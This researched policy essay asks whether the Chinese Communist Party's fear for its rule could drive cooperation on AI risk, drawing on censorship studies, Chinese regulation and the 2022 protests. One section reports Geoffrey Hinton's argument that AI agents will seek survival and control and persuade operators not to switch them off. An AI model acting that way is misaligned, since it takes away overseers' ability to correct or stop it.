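# Fear for party rule as a reason for China to cooperate on AI risk

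## The argument that fear for party rule could lead Beijing to cooperate

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949 and tolerates no organised rival. It censors what people publish and read, and it tries to stop protests before they spread. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects both efforts. A chatbot can repeat facts that censors have deleted elsewhere, while facial recognition software helps police find people who attended a protest. China and the United States build the world's most advanced AI systems, so an international effort to limit AI's dangers will achieve little without Beijing's cooperation.

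Some people who follow AI policy think the Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing power could lead it to cooperate on AI risk. They reason that party leaders who believe AI could weaken or end their rule have a selfish motive to restrain it, and may want to do so together with Western governments. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on trust or shared values. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects national and political self-interest to guide what each country does about AI safety, and staying in power is among the strongest political interests. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI and to set up a line of communication for serious incidents, but the agreement alone doesn't show what motivated Beijing.

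### Political security and the word *anquan*

Political security is the party's term for the safety of its own rule and of the political system. It is part of the "holistic approach to national security", a doctrine the government restated in a white paper in May 2025. In the abstract published by the state news agency Xinhua (2025), the people's security is the ultimate goal and political security is fundamental. But in practice, keeping the party in power has long been the government's highest priority, according to a New York Times report that Infobae published in Spanish as *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026).

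The term covers much that a Western government would regard as ordinary politics. For instance, China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that sample questions for testing Chinese chatbots treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

A second difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and readers can often tell which only from context. In English, "AI safety" usually refers to accidents and extreme risks, such as a system that escapes its operators. *Anquan* also covers protection against hackers and content security, the regulatory aim of keeping AI systems from producing politically or socially forbidden output. As Sheehan explained in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), the ambiguity blurs the line between extreme risks and these other concerns, and some translators write "safety/security"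 when they cannot decide.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a commitment on AI *anquan* that included testing their models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw this as a sign that developers in both countries agreed on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project disagreed. Ten of the signatories had also contributed to official *anquan* standards that put violations of the party's "core socialist values" at the top of the list of risks, and he thought these standards were a better guide to what the companies had promised.

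Context sometimes suggests that *anquan* refers to accidents. In July 2024 the party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan* in the decision of the Third Plenum, a major policy document. Sheehan noticed that the phrase came after food safety, drug safety and the control of biological hazards, and that the document dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, but he did not determine which ones.

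The most quoted official text that mentions AI and political security together is less clear. On 30 May 2023 Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission, the party body that coordinates security policy. According to the English summary from China's State Council, officials were told, in a single sentence, to "maintain political security, improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence", and to work on early-warning systems, law and public education. The Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) also quoted a Beijing newspaper on the need to ensure the "safety" of AI. "Safety" and "security" here both translate *anquan*.

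The sentence lists tasks. It puts AI on the agenda of the body that guards party rule, which matters, but in the summary the commission never calls AI a danger to that rule or explains how it would be one.

### Elon Musk's account of July 2023

The clearest public version of the argument came six weeks later from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and then the owner of Twitter. On 12 July 2023 he held an audio discussion on Twitter with US Representatives Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat. Both sat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which Gallagher chaired. According to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, Musk said that on a recent trip to China he had talked at length with senior leaders about AI safety and had told them that a "digital superintelligence", a system smarter than any human at anything,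 could replace the party as the country's ruler.

Chowdhury's *Elon Musk says he told China's leaders that if a 'digital superintelligence'* quotes Musk on how they received his message: "I think that did resonate," he said. "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence." Musk also said that the Chinese were regulating AI because the risk concerned them, and he told Khanna that they were interested in a cooperative international framework. According to Butts's *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*, he said the main obstacle to regulation elsewhere was the worry that Beijing would stay out and gain an advantage.

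Nobody else has confirmed the conversations. The MIT Technology Review newsletter *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* pieced the visit together from Chinese government notices and social media. Musk landed in Beijing on 30 May and met Qin Gang, the foreign minister, the same day. He met the ministers in charge of commerce and technology on 31 May, and Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, on 1 June. Reuters also reported a meeting with Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the party's sixth-ranking official, which neither Musk nor the government had made public. None of the reported meetings was with Xi. The newsletter mentions only commercial topics. Musk opposed the decoupling of American and Chinese supply chains, and he thanked the commerce minister and acknowledged Shanghai's help in letting Tesla's factory resume production during the city's 2022 lockdown.

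Musk had a lot at stake in China. It was Tesla's second-largest market, and the Shanghai factory built over half of the cars Tesla sold worldwide in 2022. Beijing was worried about Starlink, his satellite internet service, because it can bypass communication blackouts. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Musk acknowledged on the call that he had "some vested interests" in the country. He had launched an AI company, xAI, that same day, which gave him a stake in how governments regulate the technology. His account may still be true, but these interests gave him reasons to describe Beijing as a willing partner, and the account is his own impression of how listeners took a point he had made to them.

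Musk's evidence from regulation is also weaker than it sounds. China's first two sets of AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, predate his trip, and Sheehan says they aimed to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and content that infringed people's rights. A government can write such rules without considering superintelligence. The National Security Commission met the day Musk landed, so AI was already on its agenda before his warnings could have had much effect.

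Gallagher raised two objections on the same call. First, he questioned the party's record abroad, asking, "In what other international framework have they been a constructive actor?", as quoted in The Washington Times. He cited the sharing of risky virus research with China as cooperation that, in his view, had ended in disaster. Second, he doubted that Chinese leaders would slow their work on AI even if they took Musk's warning to heart, and he expected Xi to use the technology for "total techno totalitarian control". On this view, fear for party rule is real but gives Chinese leaders a reason to pursue AI, because they want better tools for keeping power.

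### Geoffrey Hinton's version

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, makes a more general case that does not depend on what anyone in Beijing told him. He presented it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. People are building AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports his argument that such agents will want to survive and to gain more control, because both help them reach the goals that people set. He argued that once they are much cleverer than their operators, they will talk the operators out of switching them off.

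No government wants an AI takeover. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," Hinton told Jin and Qian, and he expected any country that found a way to prevent a takeover to share it gladly. In an earlier PBS interview, *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, he compared the danger to global nuclear war, a threat to Chinese, Americans and Europeans alike.

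The proposal requires countries to share safety techniques, which they will do only if sharing does not also make a rival's AI more powerful. Hinton thinks this may be possible. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) quotes him as saying that the methods for making an AI benevolent may be "moderately independent" of those for making it smarter. He would have each country do its own research on benevolence and publish the results.

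Hinton also said he did not expect countries to cooperate on "cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons or fake videos for manipulating public opinion", according to RT's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*. RT is a Russian state outlet, and its report gets his Nobel Prize wrong, so the quotation may not be exact. China Daily's summary is vaguer but agrees in substance that countries will not always work together against dangerous uses of AI, and that they will work together to keep it under human control. Cooperation against dangerous uses is harder because states use AI in these ways against one another, and a government that plants false videos abroad has no interest in a treaty that would stop it.

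### Fear of dissent and fear of loss of control

Hinton considers cooperation hopeless on some AI risks, including the manipulation of opinion. This is a problem for anyone who wants to base cooperation on the party's fears, because manipulated opinion is one of the things Chinese security officials talk about most. The phrase "threat to party rule" covers both this fear and the kind that Hinton thinks could lead to cooperation.

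Fear of dissent is the fear that people might use AI to learn things the party hides, say things it forbids, or organise. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the fullest official statement of this fear in September 2026, in the state magazine *China Cyberspace*. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that he listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Part of the worry, as the translator Cowhig (2026) summarises it in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, is that AI can produce persuasive, varied and human-sounding comments so cheaply that a hostile network could turn them out on an industrial scale and endanger the party's hold on government. Chen also warned of forged video and audio. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Infobae that officials dread, for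 example, a fake announcement by Xi that spreads before anyone can deny it.

Western governments and Beijing both dislike forged videos, but their interests overlap less than this suggests. The Ministry of State Security has also warned that hostile forces could use AI to spread information about protests inside China, the crackdown on Muslim ethnic groups, or Taiwan, according to IANS's *Chinese govt fears open-source AI could undermine information control*, which relays a New York Times report. The ministry objects to material that departs from the official account, even if it is true, so no Western government could help enforce that standard without taking part in censorship.

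Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Musk and Hinton had this fear in mind, and Western governments share it. It also bears on party rule because, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an AI that escapes human control has also escaped the party's control.

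Official Chinese language on this fear has become more explicit. In his keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi (2026) called for AI to remain "always under human control" and for constant work to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, knew of no earlier occasion when Xi had spoken specifically of losing control of AI. She added that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, or a preference for domestic technology, and that the speech did not show whether leaders worry about AI with aims of its own. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, suggested another motive: as Chinese models approach the frontier, leaders gain credibility abroad by showing that they share international concerns.

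MIRI, an American advocacy group, collects such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. Most of the official statements on its list come from speeches and declarations for foreign audiences. MIRI quotes Xi on human control but leaves out his next sentence, in which he opposed "overstretching" the idea of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Chen, writing in a domestic magazine, focused on hostile forces and foreign spies. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* describes political security as the centre of Chen's article.

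### Four claims

For fear for party rule to produce cooperation, four things have to be true.

1. Party leaders see AI as a threat to their rule. Warnings that they address to their own officials, and then back with rules or money, would count for this. It would count against it if the warnings came mostly in speeches to foreigners, or if leaders treated AI chiefly as a means of staying in power.

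2. AI would help dissent more than it helps the police. Support would come from cases in which AI let people in China learn of a protest, or organise one, in spite of the censors. Cases in which it let the police identify protesters sooner, or made unrest rarer, would tell against it.

3. The measures that this fear produces also reduce dangers that Western governments care about. Rules that oblige developers to test for dangerous abilities, or to keep a working means of stopping a system, would be evidence in favour. Rules that only make them filter political speech would be evidence against.

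4. Beijing needs foreign help to get these measures, on terms the West can accept. Chinese requests for something that the country cannot easily produce alone, such as testing methods or warnings of incidents abroad, would speak for this claim. It would fail if Beijing could manage by itself, or if its price were help with censorship or looser American controls on chip exports.

Some versions of the argument don't need all four claims. Musk and Hinton rely on loss of control alone, so they don't need claim 2, because an AI that escaped control would threaten the party however useful AI had been to the police. Claim 3 is also easy to defend in their version, since the measure that protects the party also addresses the shared danger. Someone who starts from fear of dissent has to defend all four claims, and in particular has to explain how a filter on political speech makes anyone outside China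 safer.

Claim 4 matters in both versions because a government that fears for its rule can regulate AI at home without signing an international agreement. The claim distinguishes similar worries from common ground, meaning a measure that both sides want and that each needs the other's help to obtain. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He expects each country to act on safety for its own reasons, regardless of what the other does, and sees room for a limited exchange of testing methods, a field in which American research is more established. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, is more doubtful. He told Infobae that Chen's article had drawn a red line ahead of the talks with Washington, and that Beijing would never trade political security for an international agreement on AI safety.

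## What Chinese censors remove: criticism or calls to assemble

Claim 1 is about what party leaders fear, and censorship is better evidence of that than speeches are. Censorship takes a great deal of labour, and the government's choice of which posts to delete shows which ones worry it.

Many researchers assumed that Chinese censors mainly removed criticism of the state. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested this against the theory that censors mainly try to stop people from acting together outside state control. They called the likelihood of such action "collective action potential". Under the first theory, censors would remove a post that insults a mayor but leave up one that praises the government during a riot. Under the second, they would do the reverse.

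### Deleted posts in 2011

Chinese websites must censor their own users, and the government can fine them or shut them down if they fail. In 2011, people did most of this censorship by hand after posts had gone online. This delay let King and colleagues use software to download posts from 1,382 sites in the first half of the year, before censors had read them, and then check repeatedly which ones had been deleted. Deletions were easy to recognise because the sites put up a notice.

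The researchers chose 85 topics that they expected to differ in political sensitivity, from a popular video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. They collected 3,674,698 posts on these topics and picked 127,283 at random for closer analysis. Further collections brought the total to 11,382,221. Censors removed about 13% of all posts. A topic's sensitivity only weakly predicted removal, with censors removing 24% of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16% on the least sensitive.

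The events behind the posts predicted much more. Online discussion comes in bursts, and the researchers traced each of 87 bursts to an event. They counted an event as having collective action potential if it met one of three conditions:

- it involved a protest or a crowd gathering offline;
- it concerned someone who had organised or incited such action before;
- it touched on nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests before.

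The other categories were government policy, other news, pornography and criticism of the censors. Two coders working separately agreed on 86 of the 87 events.

To measure the censors' reaction, the researchers took the share of posts removed during a burst and subtracted the share removed at other times. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective action potential, −1 for policy and −4 for other news. A surge of posts about a new policy therefore brought no extra deletions on average.

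Censors were about as likely to remove a post that supported the government as one that criticised it. They removed about 80% of both kinds of post about the arrest of Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in the city of Fuzhou, and about 10% of both kinds about the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices. For example, they deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's work on housing demolition, but left up one that accused the party of breaking its promise of democracy and mentioned Tiananmen.

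Censors also removed talk of a rush to buy salt, which began with a false rumour that the iodine in it would protect people from the Fukushima nuclear accident. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but it brought crowds into the shops. Pornography and criticism of the censors disappeared at high rates whatever the event.

Censors were therefore looking for more than calls to assemble. King and colleagues think censors judged the event a post was about rather than the individual post. Deciding whether a post concerns a protest is easier than deciding whether it might cause one, and news of a protest can itself bring more people out.

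### The experiment of 2013

The first study could not observe posts that websites had stopped before publication. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts wrote the posts themselves. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, and their team submitted 1,200 unique posts about current events between April and July 2013.

Each account posted twice. Some supported the government in a post about a protest or similar event and criticised it in a post about an unrelated policy, while others did the reverse. The pair each account received, the order of the posts and the events they discussed were chosen at random. The same group of assistants wrote all four kinds of post, using the same keywords and keeping the lengths similar, so differences in style or vocabulary could not explain the results.

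Four events had collective action potential under the researchers' definition. A Tibetan woman burned herself to death in protest, and her funeral drew demonstrators. Villagers in Fujian province clashed with police over land taken for a golf course. In Xinjiang, 24 people died in a confrontation between Uyghurs and police. Ai Weiwei released an album about his imprisonment, which the researchers counted because of his past activism.

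Writing about one of these events rather than a policy raised the probability of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made almost no difference. The team also tested two cases just outside the definition, a protest that had spread only online and a march in Hong Kong. Neither clearly increased censorship, which suggests that censors cared most about crowds on mainland streets.

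King and colleagues also set up their own discussion forum inside China to learn how the censorship software worked. They bought a web address, rented server space and installed a popular forum program, but kept the site closed to outsiders. The program could hold posts for review by keyword, author or internet address, and delete them in bulk. The supplier's support staff readily explained how to satisfy the government and recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

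Of the 100 sites, 66 used automatic review on at least some posts. It held back 40% of all the posts the team submitted, and 63% of those never appeared. It worked mainly by matching keywords such as "masses", "incident" and "corruption", so it also held back posts that praised the government's anti-corruption policy. Almost all the extra censorship of protest topics came from people reading the posts.

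### Why a government might leave criticism online

King and colleagues suggest that censors allow complaints because they are useful to the central government. Complaints reveal which local officials are corrupt or incompetent, and leaders who replace those officials look responsive. A million people complaining pose little danger as long as they don't act together. This motive is plausible, but the data show only what censors deleted, and the researchers found no evidence on whether anyone in government designed the pattern.

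The government also adds posts of its own. Many Chinese internet users believe that it pays a "50-cent party" of commenters 50 cents per post to argue with its critics. King, Pan and Roberts tested this belief in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), using leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. The emails contained 43,757 posts that workers had reported to the office in 2013 and 2014. More than 200 government agencies had written nearly all of them, and the researchers found no sign that the writers were paid per post.

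The people writing the posts hardly ever argued with anyone. About 80% of the posts were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. They came in bursts, some of them after unrest. After riots in Shanshan, a county in Xinjiang, the district produced 1,100 posts, many of them on subjects such as Xi's "China Dream" and local economic development. The researchers concluded that the posts were meant to distract people from events that might lead to collective action, but they did not measure whether this worked.

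The researchers extrapolated their national estimate of 448 million fabricated posts a year from one district, Zhanggong. The archive held 30,215 posts from one year. They multiplied this by about five, because they had found 1,031 suspected government accounts in the district and only 202 of them were in the archive. That gave 154,216 posts, or 0.53 for each internet user in Zhanggong. They applied this rate to the towns and countryside of Jiangxi, and then the province's average to the whole country.

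The number is reliable only if other places behave like Zhanggong. The evidence about content is better, because suspected accounts in a random sample of 100 counties also posted mostly cheerleading. When the researchers asked owners of suspected accounts across China whether they had experience of such work, 59% of those who replied said yes, close to the 57% among known government posters in Zhanggong.

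### Criticism that censors do not tolerate

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, found that many of the posts in the 2013 study's sample appeared while the government was running consultation campaigns, in which it asked the public to criticise policy proposals. Censors may have spared those posts because the government had invited them, so the sample is weaker evidence of how censors treat uninvited criticism. After reanalysing the data and reading censorship directives, they called for a more conservative version of the thesis.

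The experiment only partly resolves this objection. The researchers randomly assigned who criticised the government, but they chose the policies themselves, and officials may have wanted comments on some of those too. The result also depends partly on how collective action potential is defined. An album by Ai Weiwei qualifies because of who made it, but a censor might have deleted posts about it simply because he is a prominent critic.

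Criticism of the party's right to rule may be another exception. In *Dilemma of Criticism*, Shao (2018) ran a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals. They tended to tolerate complaints about the government's performance, such as failures in public services, but block challenges to the party's leading role. They were far more likely to censor a complaint if it also contained such a challenge. Shao considers the collective action theory well supported but unable to explain every censorship decision.

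At least in late 2013, people could mock Xi Jinping on social media without a much greater risk of their posts being deleted than if they supported him. That December, he queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant, and the visit prompted online comments on subjects from house prices to the absence of elections. King and colleagues collected 82,280 posts and estimated that censors removed 18% of those critical of Xi and 14% of those supporting him, a difference within the margin of error.

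*Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* (2023) studies a different kind of site, one that republishes essays by Chinese intellectuals. Its leaked database holds 144,280 articles from 2000 to 2020, of which the site had removed 5,406 on official orders. Some authors had lost single articles, typically ones that contradicted official policy, history or values. Others had lost all their articles, and the main predictor of this was a record of derogatory attacks on the party's supreme leaders. Having taken part in a major resistance movement made little or no difference, which is hard to explain if censors care only about collective action.

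The evidence that censors protect leaders is stronger than the evidence that they do so more under Xi. The database of essays also covers his predecessors. Around the party congress of October 2017, the messaging app WeChat blocked keyword combinations about Xi at higher rates, and for longer, than other content. But a keyword filter works differently from the human censors in the earlier studies, and no matching figures are available for an earlier leader.

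The finding that posts about protests attract heavy censorship has held up against these objections, but the finding that criticism is safe applies more narrowly. It fits complaints about policies and local officials, especially complaints the government has asked for, better than it fits challenges to one-party rule or well-known writers' insults to leaders. The posts date from 2011 to 2013, so they cannot show how much criticism censors tolerate in 2026.

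### "Social mobilisation capability" in Chinese law

Chinese regulators have turned a similar concern into a legal category. In November 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued provisions on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". "Social mobilisation capability" means a service's ability to move the public to act. The term had appeared a year earlier in CAC rules on new technologies for online news, which used it to grade how much scrutiny a technology needed.

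The 2018 provisions cover forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, short video, live streaming and similar services. They also cover anything else that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to do something specific. The company must carry out a security assessment, or hire someone else to do it, in any of five situations:

- it launches such a service or adds such a function;
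- new technology greatly changes the service's influence on opinion or its power to mobilise;
- a large rise in the number of users has the same effect;
- illegal or harmful information spreads in a way that shows existing safeguards to be inadequate;
- the local CAC office or police demand an assessment in writing.

In the first two situations the company has to submit its report before the launch or change. In the others it has 30 working days.

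The assessment covers whether the company verifies users' real identities, keeps logs of what they do and post, and employs people to review content. It also covers how the company will help the police and the state security agencies. One item concerns technical measures against the risk that the "social mobilisation function" gets out of control (*shikong*, 失控). Writers on AI also use *shikong* for loss of control, but in the 2018 provisions it refers to the mobilisation of people through a service, not to machines that disobey their operators.

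The law is broader than the collective action theory. It applies to any service with public opinion attributes *or* social mobilisation capability, so it covers sites where people only air their views. The provisions set no numerical threshold for either quality, which leaves officials plenty of discretion.

Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, applied the phrase to AI. They cover software that ranks posts, chooses what each user sees, filters search results or generates content. A provider whose service has public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability must register its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch, and submit a self-assessment. It must also undergo a security assessment. The rules forbid providers to manipulate trending lists or create fake accounts to influence public opinion. The 2023 measures on generative AI use the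 same phrase to define which chatbots need assessment and registration.

### Which AI functions the party has most reason to fear

If the censors' past behaviour is a guide, the party should worry most about AI that connects people. A recommendation system can show a local grievance to thousands of residents on the same afternoon. An AI agent that could find people with the same complaint, write to each of them and arrange a meeting would be even more worrying, because it would do an organiser's work. Software that writes posts in bulk should also worry the party. Zhanggong's officials wrote their bursts of posts by hand to distract from unrest, and an opponent could use a language model to publicise unrest in the same way. Chen Yixin warned about a similar flood of machine-written comments.

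A chatbot that criticises housing policy in a private conversation should worry officials less, since only one person reads the answer and nobody else learns that he agrees with it. News of an ongoing protest is more dangerous, even in private, because the user may decide to join. Answers that ridicule Xi or question the party's right to rule don't help anyone organise, but the evidence from essays and media professionals suggests that officials would want to block them anyway.

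The regulations support claim 1 because they bind Chinese companies and treat some AI services as a possible threat to political security. But the threat they describe comes from people using the services, so they are evidence of the fear of dissent and almost no evidence of a fear of losing control of AI.

The 2013 experiment also suggests a reason for the party to want better AI. Keyword filters could not distinguish praise of an anti-corruption campaign from an accusation of corruption, so websites had to employ many people to do this. A language model that reads posts in context could take over much of that work.

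## The protests of November 2022 and what AI could add for organisers

In late November 2022, protesters in many Chinese cities copied one another, even though censors deleted news of the protests to stop them from spreading. How the protesters managed this is relevant to claim 2, that AI would help dissent more than it helps the police.

On 24 November a fire broke out in an apartment building under COVID-19 lockdown in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Most of the building's residents were Uyghurs. The fire burned for about three hours, and the authorities said that ten people had died. China Digital Times' *Mourning for Victims of Urumqi Fire Escalates into Nationwide Anti-Lockdown, Anti-Government Protests* reports that Uyghur groups put the toll dozens higher, and that pandemic barriers may have kept residents from escaping. According to Hong Kong Free Press, crowds soon gathered in major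 cities and at dozens of universities, and some people chanted against the government, which is rare in China. A few called for Xi Jinping to step down.

### How news of the fire got past the censors

Many people had practised getting around censorship a month earlier, in October 2022, when Peng Lifa hung banners against Xi on the Sitong Bridge in Beijing and censors rushed to delete the pictures. The World (2023) reported that people then shared the video through AirDrop, an Apple feature that sends files directly between nearby phones, so no website can remove them. People in chat groups also shared instructions for setting up a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a server abroad to get around the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

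Videos of the Urumqi fire first appeared on Chinese apps such as WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Residents also sent friends abroad clips of the protests to post outside the Chinese internet (Global Voices, *Rare street protests across China*, 2022). Chinese censors could not delete a clip from Twitter or Instagram, and anyone in China with a VPN could watch it there and pass it on. Vesteinsson and Datt's *Chinese Protesters and the Global Internet Need One Another* says that many users got around the firewall this way.

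People on Chinese sites relied on irony, flooding official posts with comments such as "good" and "correct", according to *How Chinese Netizens Swamped China's Internet Controls*. A keyword filter would not normally block these words.

Organising took place mostly on foreign apps. Inquirer's *Dating apps and Telegram* describes Telegram groups for individual cities, and protesters who messaged each other on dating apps because they hoped the police watched those apps less closely. A few hours before people gathered in Shanghai and Chengdu, flyers and map locations circulated on Telegram, Instagram and Twitter. Users also shared advice on wiping their phones if the police detained them.

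All these routes had weak points. VPNs are illegal for most people in China. Apple had recently changed AirDrop there so that a phone stayed visible to others nearby for only ten minutes at a time. Twitter had just changed owners, and China Digital Times noted growing doubts about whether it could still keep out "malicious interference", or even stay online.

To identify people who had been in the crowds, the police stopped people in the street and checked their phones for VPNs, Twitter and Telegram. According to Third Way, an American think tank, they also seized phones for their data, ran facial recognition on camera footage, and used phone-tower records to find people who had been near a protest. Many they questioned had only been passing by. The number of people detained is unknown, but those detained included students and journalists.

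ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, days after the protests began, so the protests show what people could do without chatbots, though police already had facial recognition. Estimates of what newer AI would add for organisers have to rely on studies of older technology, which make up most of the evidence below.

### Protests since 2022

Protests were common in China both before and after those of November 2022. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, began counting protests and other acts of dissent in June 2022. Its China Dissent Monitor recorded 668 in the first four months, according to The Diplomat's *Grassroots Protests Are Frequent in Xi Jinping's China* (2022). Tibetan Review, citing Sky News, reports over 5,000 in 2025. The total since June 2022 had reached 15,820 by the end of June 2026.

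Most of these disputes concern money or local officials. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that homeowners led 36% of protests in the second quarter of 2026, workers 24% and rural residents 18%. Homeowners increasingly complained about their building management companies, for example over unreasonable fees. One person's death or suffering can also draw a crowd quickly. Since 2024 the Monitor has found at least 28 cases in which this brought out hundreds of people, usually to protest against local officials who they thought had responded badly.

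The counts depend on what people manage to post. The Strategist reports that the Monitor's researchers think they capture only a fraction of protests, and that they lost a source of labour data when China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group, shut down. In the second quarter of 2026 they logged 846 events, 45% fewer than a year earlier, but Freedom House attributes much of the fall to censorship. On 12 February the CAC had ordered platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". By the researchers' preliminary estimate, protest posts on Douyin then fell by half. The published totals therefore don't show how much of a drop comes from fewer protests and how much from heavier censorship.

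One person can now protest from another country. On 29 August 2025, days before a military parade in Beijing, slogans against the Communist Party lit up the side of a tower in Chongqing for 50 minutes. The man responsible, Qi Hong, had surveyed locations and practised with harmless phrases in July, according to the German broadcaster DW. He set up a projector in a hotel room, left China and switched the projector on remotely. Laurie Chen reported for Reuters, in *Chinese man staged rare protest before big military parade*, that police burst into an empty room and that one post of the video on X had 18 million views.

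Distance gave Qi some protection, but Human Rights Watch's *China's Military Pageantry Masks Popular Discontent* (2025) describes a swift police response against his family, who have since joined him in the United Kingdom. According to China Digital Times, Qi named Peng's banners and a similar remote projection in the city of Jinan in February 2023 as inspirations. The example spread from one protester to the next even though censors removed the images each time.

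### Why one person can decide whether a protest spreads

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), gave the standard account of how such examples spread. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must join before he will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs, such as the risk of arrest. Granovetter called people with a threshold of zero, who will act alone, "instigators".

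Suppose a square holds 100 people, whose thresholds for joining a protest are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts to protest. The person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the instigator still starts protesting, but nobody joins, because two people are waiting to see two others protest and everyone else is waiting for more. The protest ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a survey would show almost no difference between the two crowds.

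In 1991 the economist Timur Kuran used a related argument to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People under repression hide their opinions, so neither they nor the government can tell how close their society is to the point where protest spreads. On this model, a ruling party has reason to worry about small incidents.

AI could change the outcome in three ways. First, it could change what people know. If censors hide the instigator in the original crowd, the person with threshold 1 sees nobody protesting and stays out. A tool that carried the news past the censors would restart the protest. Second, it could change what people believe about others. In the altered crowd, a report that a second person had joined would bring out both people with threshold 2, and then everyone else, even if the report were false.

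The third is through the difficulty and risk of taking part. Anything that makes protest easier or safer lowers thresholds, but the police can also raise them. If better surveillance raised every threshold in the original crowd by one, there would be no instigator and nothing would happen.

### What people would do with uncensored information

Chen Yuyu and David Yang tested the first route by giving randomly chosen university students in Beijing free VPNs to bypass censorship for 18 months, starting in 2015 (Chen and Yang 2019, *The Impact of Media Censorship*). According to a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, the published version covers about 1,400 students, two-thirds of whom received the VPNs. An earlier draft, Chen and Yang (2018), reports a sample of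 1,800.

Free access alone had very little effect. Nearly half the students never used the tool, and fewer than 5% of those given no further encouragement used it to read foreign news.

Some of the students also received newsletters about foreign news sites, and then quizzes they could answer by reading the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*, with small cash prizes. Their reading time on that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week and remained higher after the prizes stopped. About 23% of these newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. The researchers concluded that students had underestimated what uncensored news was worth to them, and that fear of punishment was unlikely to explain their lack of interest.

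Reading it made the students 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to plan to study abroad, and it lowered their reported trust in the Chinese government by 21.3%. But Chen and Yang found no change in direct political engagement such as protesting. Students may have been reluctant to admit plans to protest in a survey, although they did admit to distrusting the government.

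Students also passed on little of this information. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In the researchers' simulation, this was too little to inform the student population, even if many more students received free access. But if every student also received the encouragement, knowledge would spread to all of them. On this account, censorship works because people don't look for censored information, and it could fail if something prompted them to.

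These students had a free tool and mostly ignored it, so effort was not their main obstacle. A chatbot takes less effort than a VPN and a foreign newspaper, but they would mostly ignore that too if it waited for questions. AI that brought up censored news unasked could do what the newsletters and quizzes did. In China, however, the software that chooses what people see belongs to companies that answer to the CAC.

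The experiment also took place in ordinary times, and demand can jump in a crisis. Chen and Yang cite research on the government's sudden blocking of Instagram in September 2014. Many users obtained tools to get back to it, then visited other blocked sites for the first time. People also had an urgent reason to learn how a VPN worked in November 2022. An AI tool that few people normally use for politics could matter a good deal during such protests.

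### How far social media spreads protests

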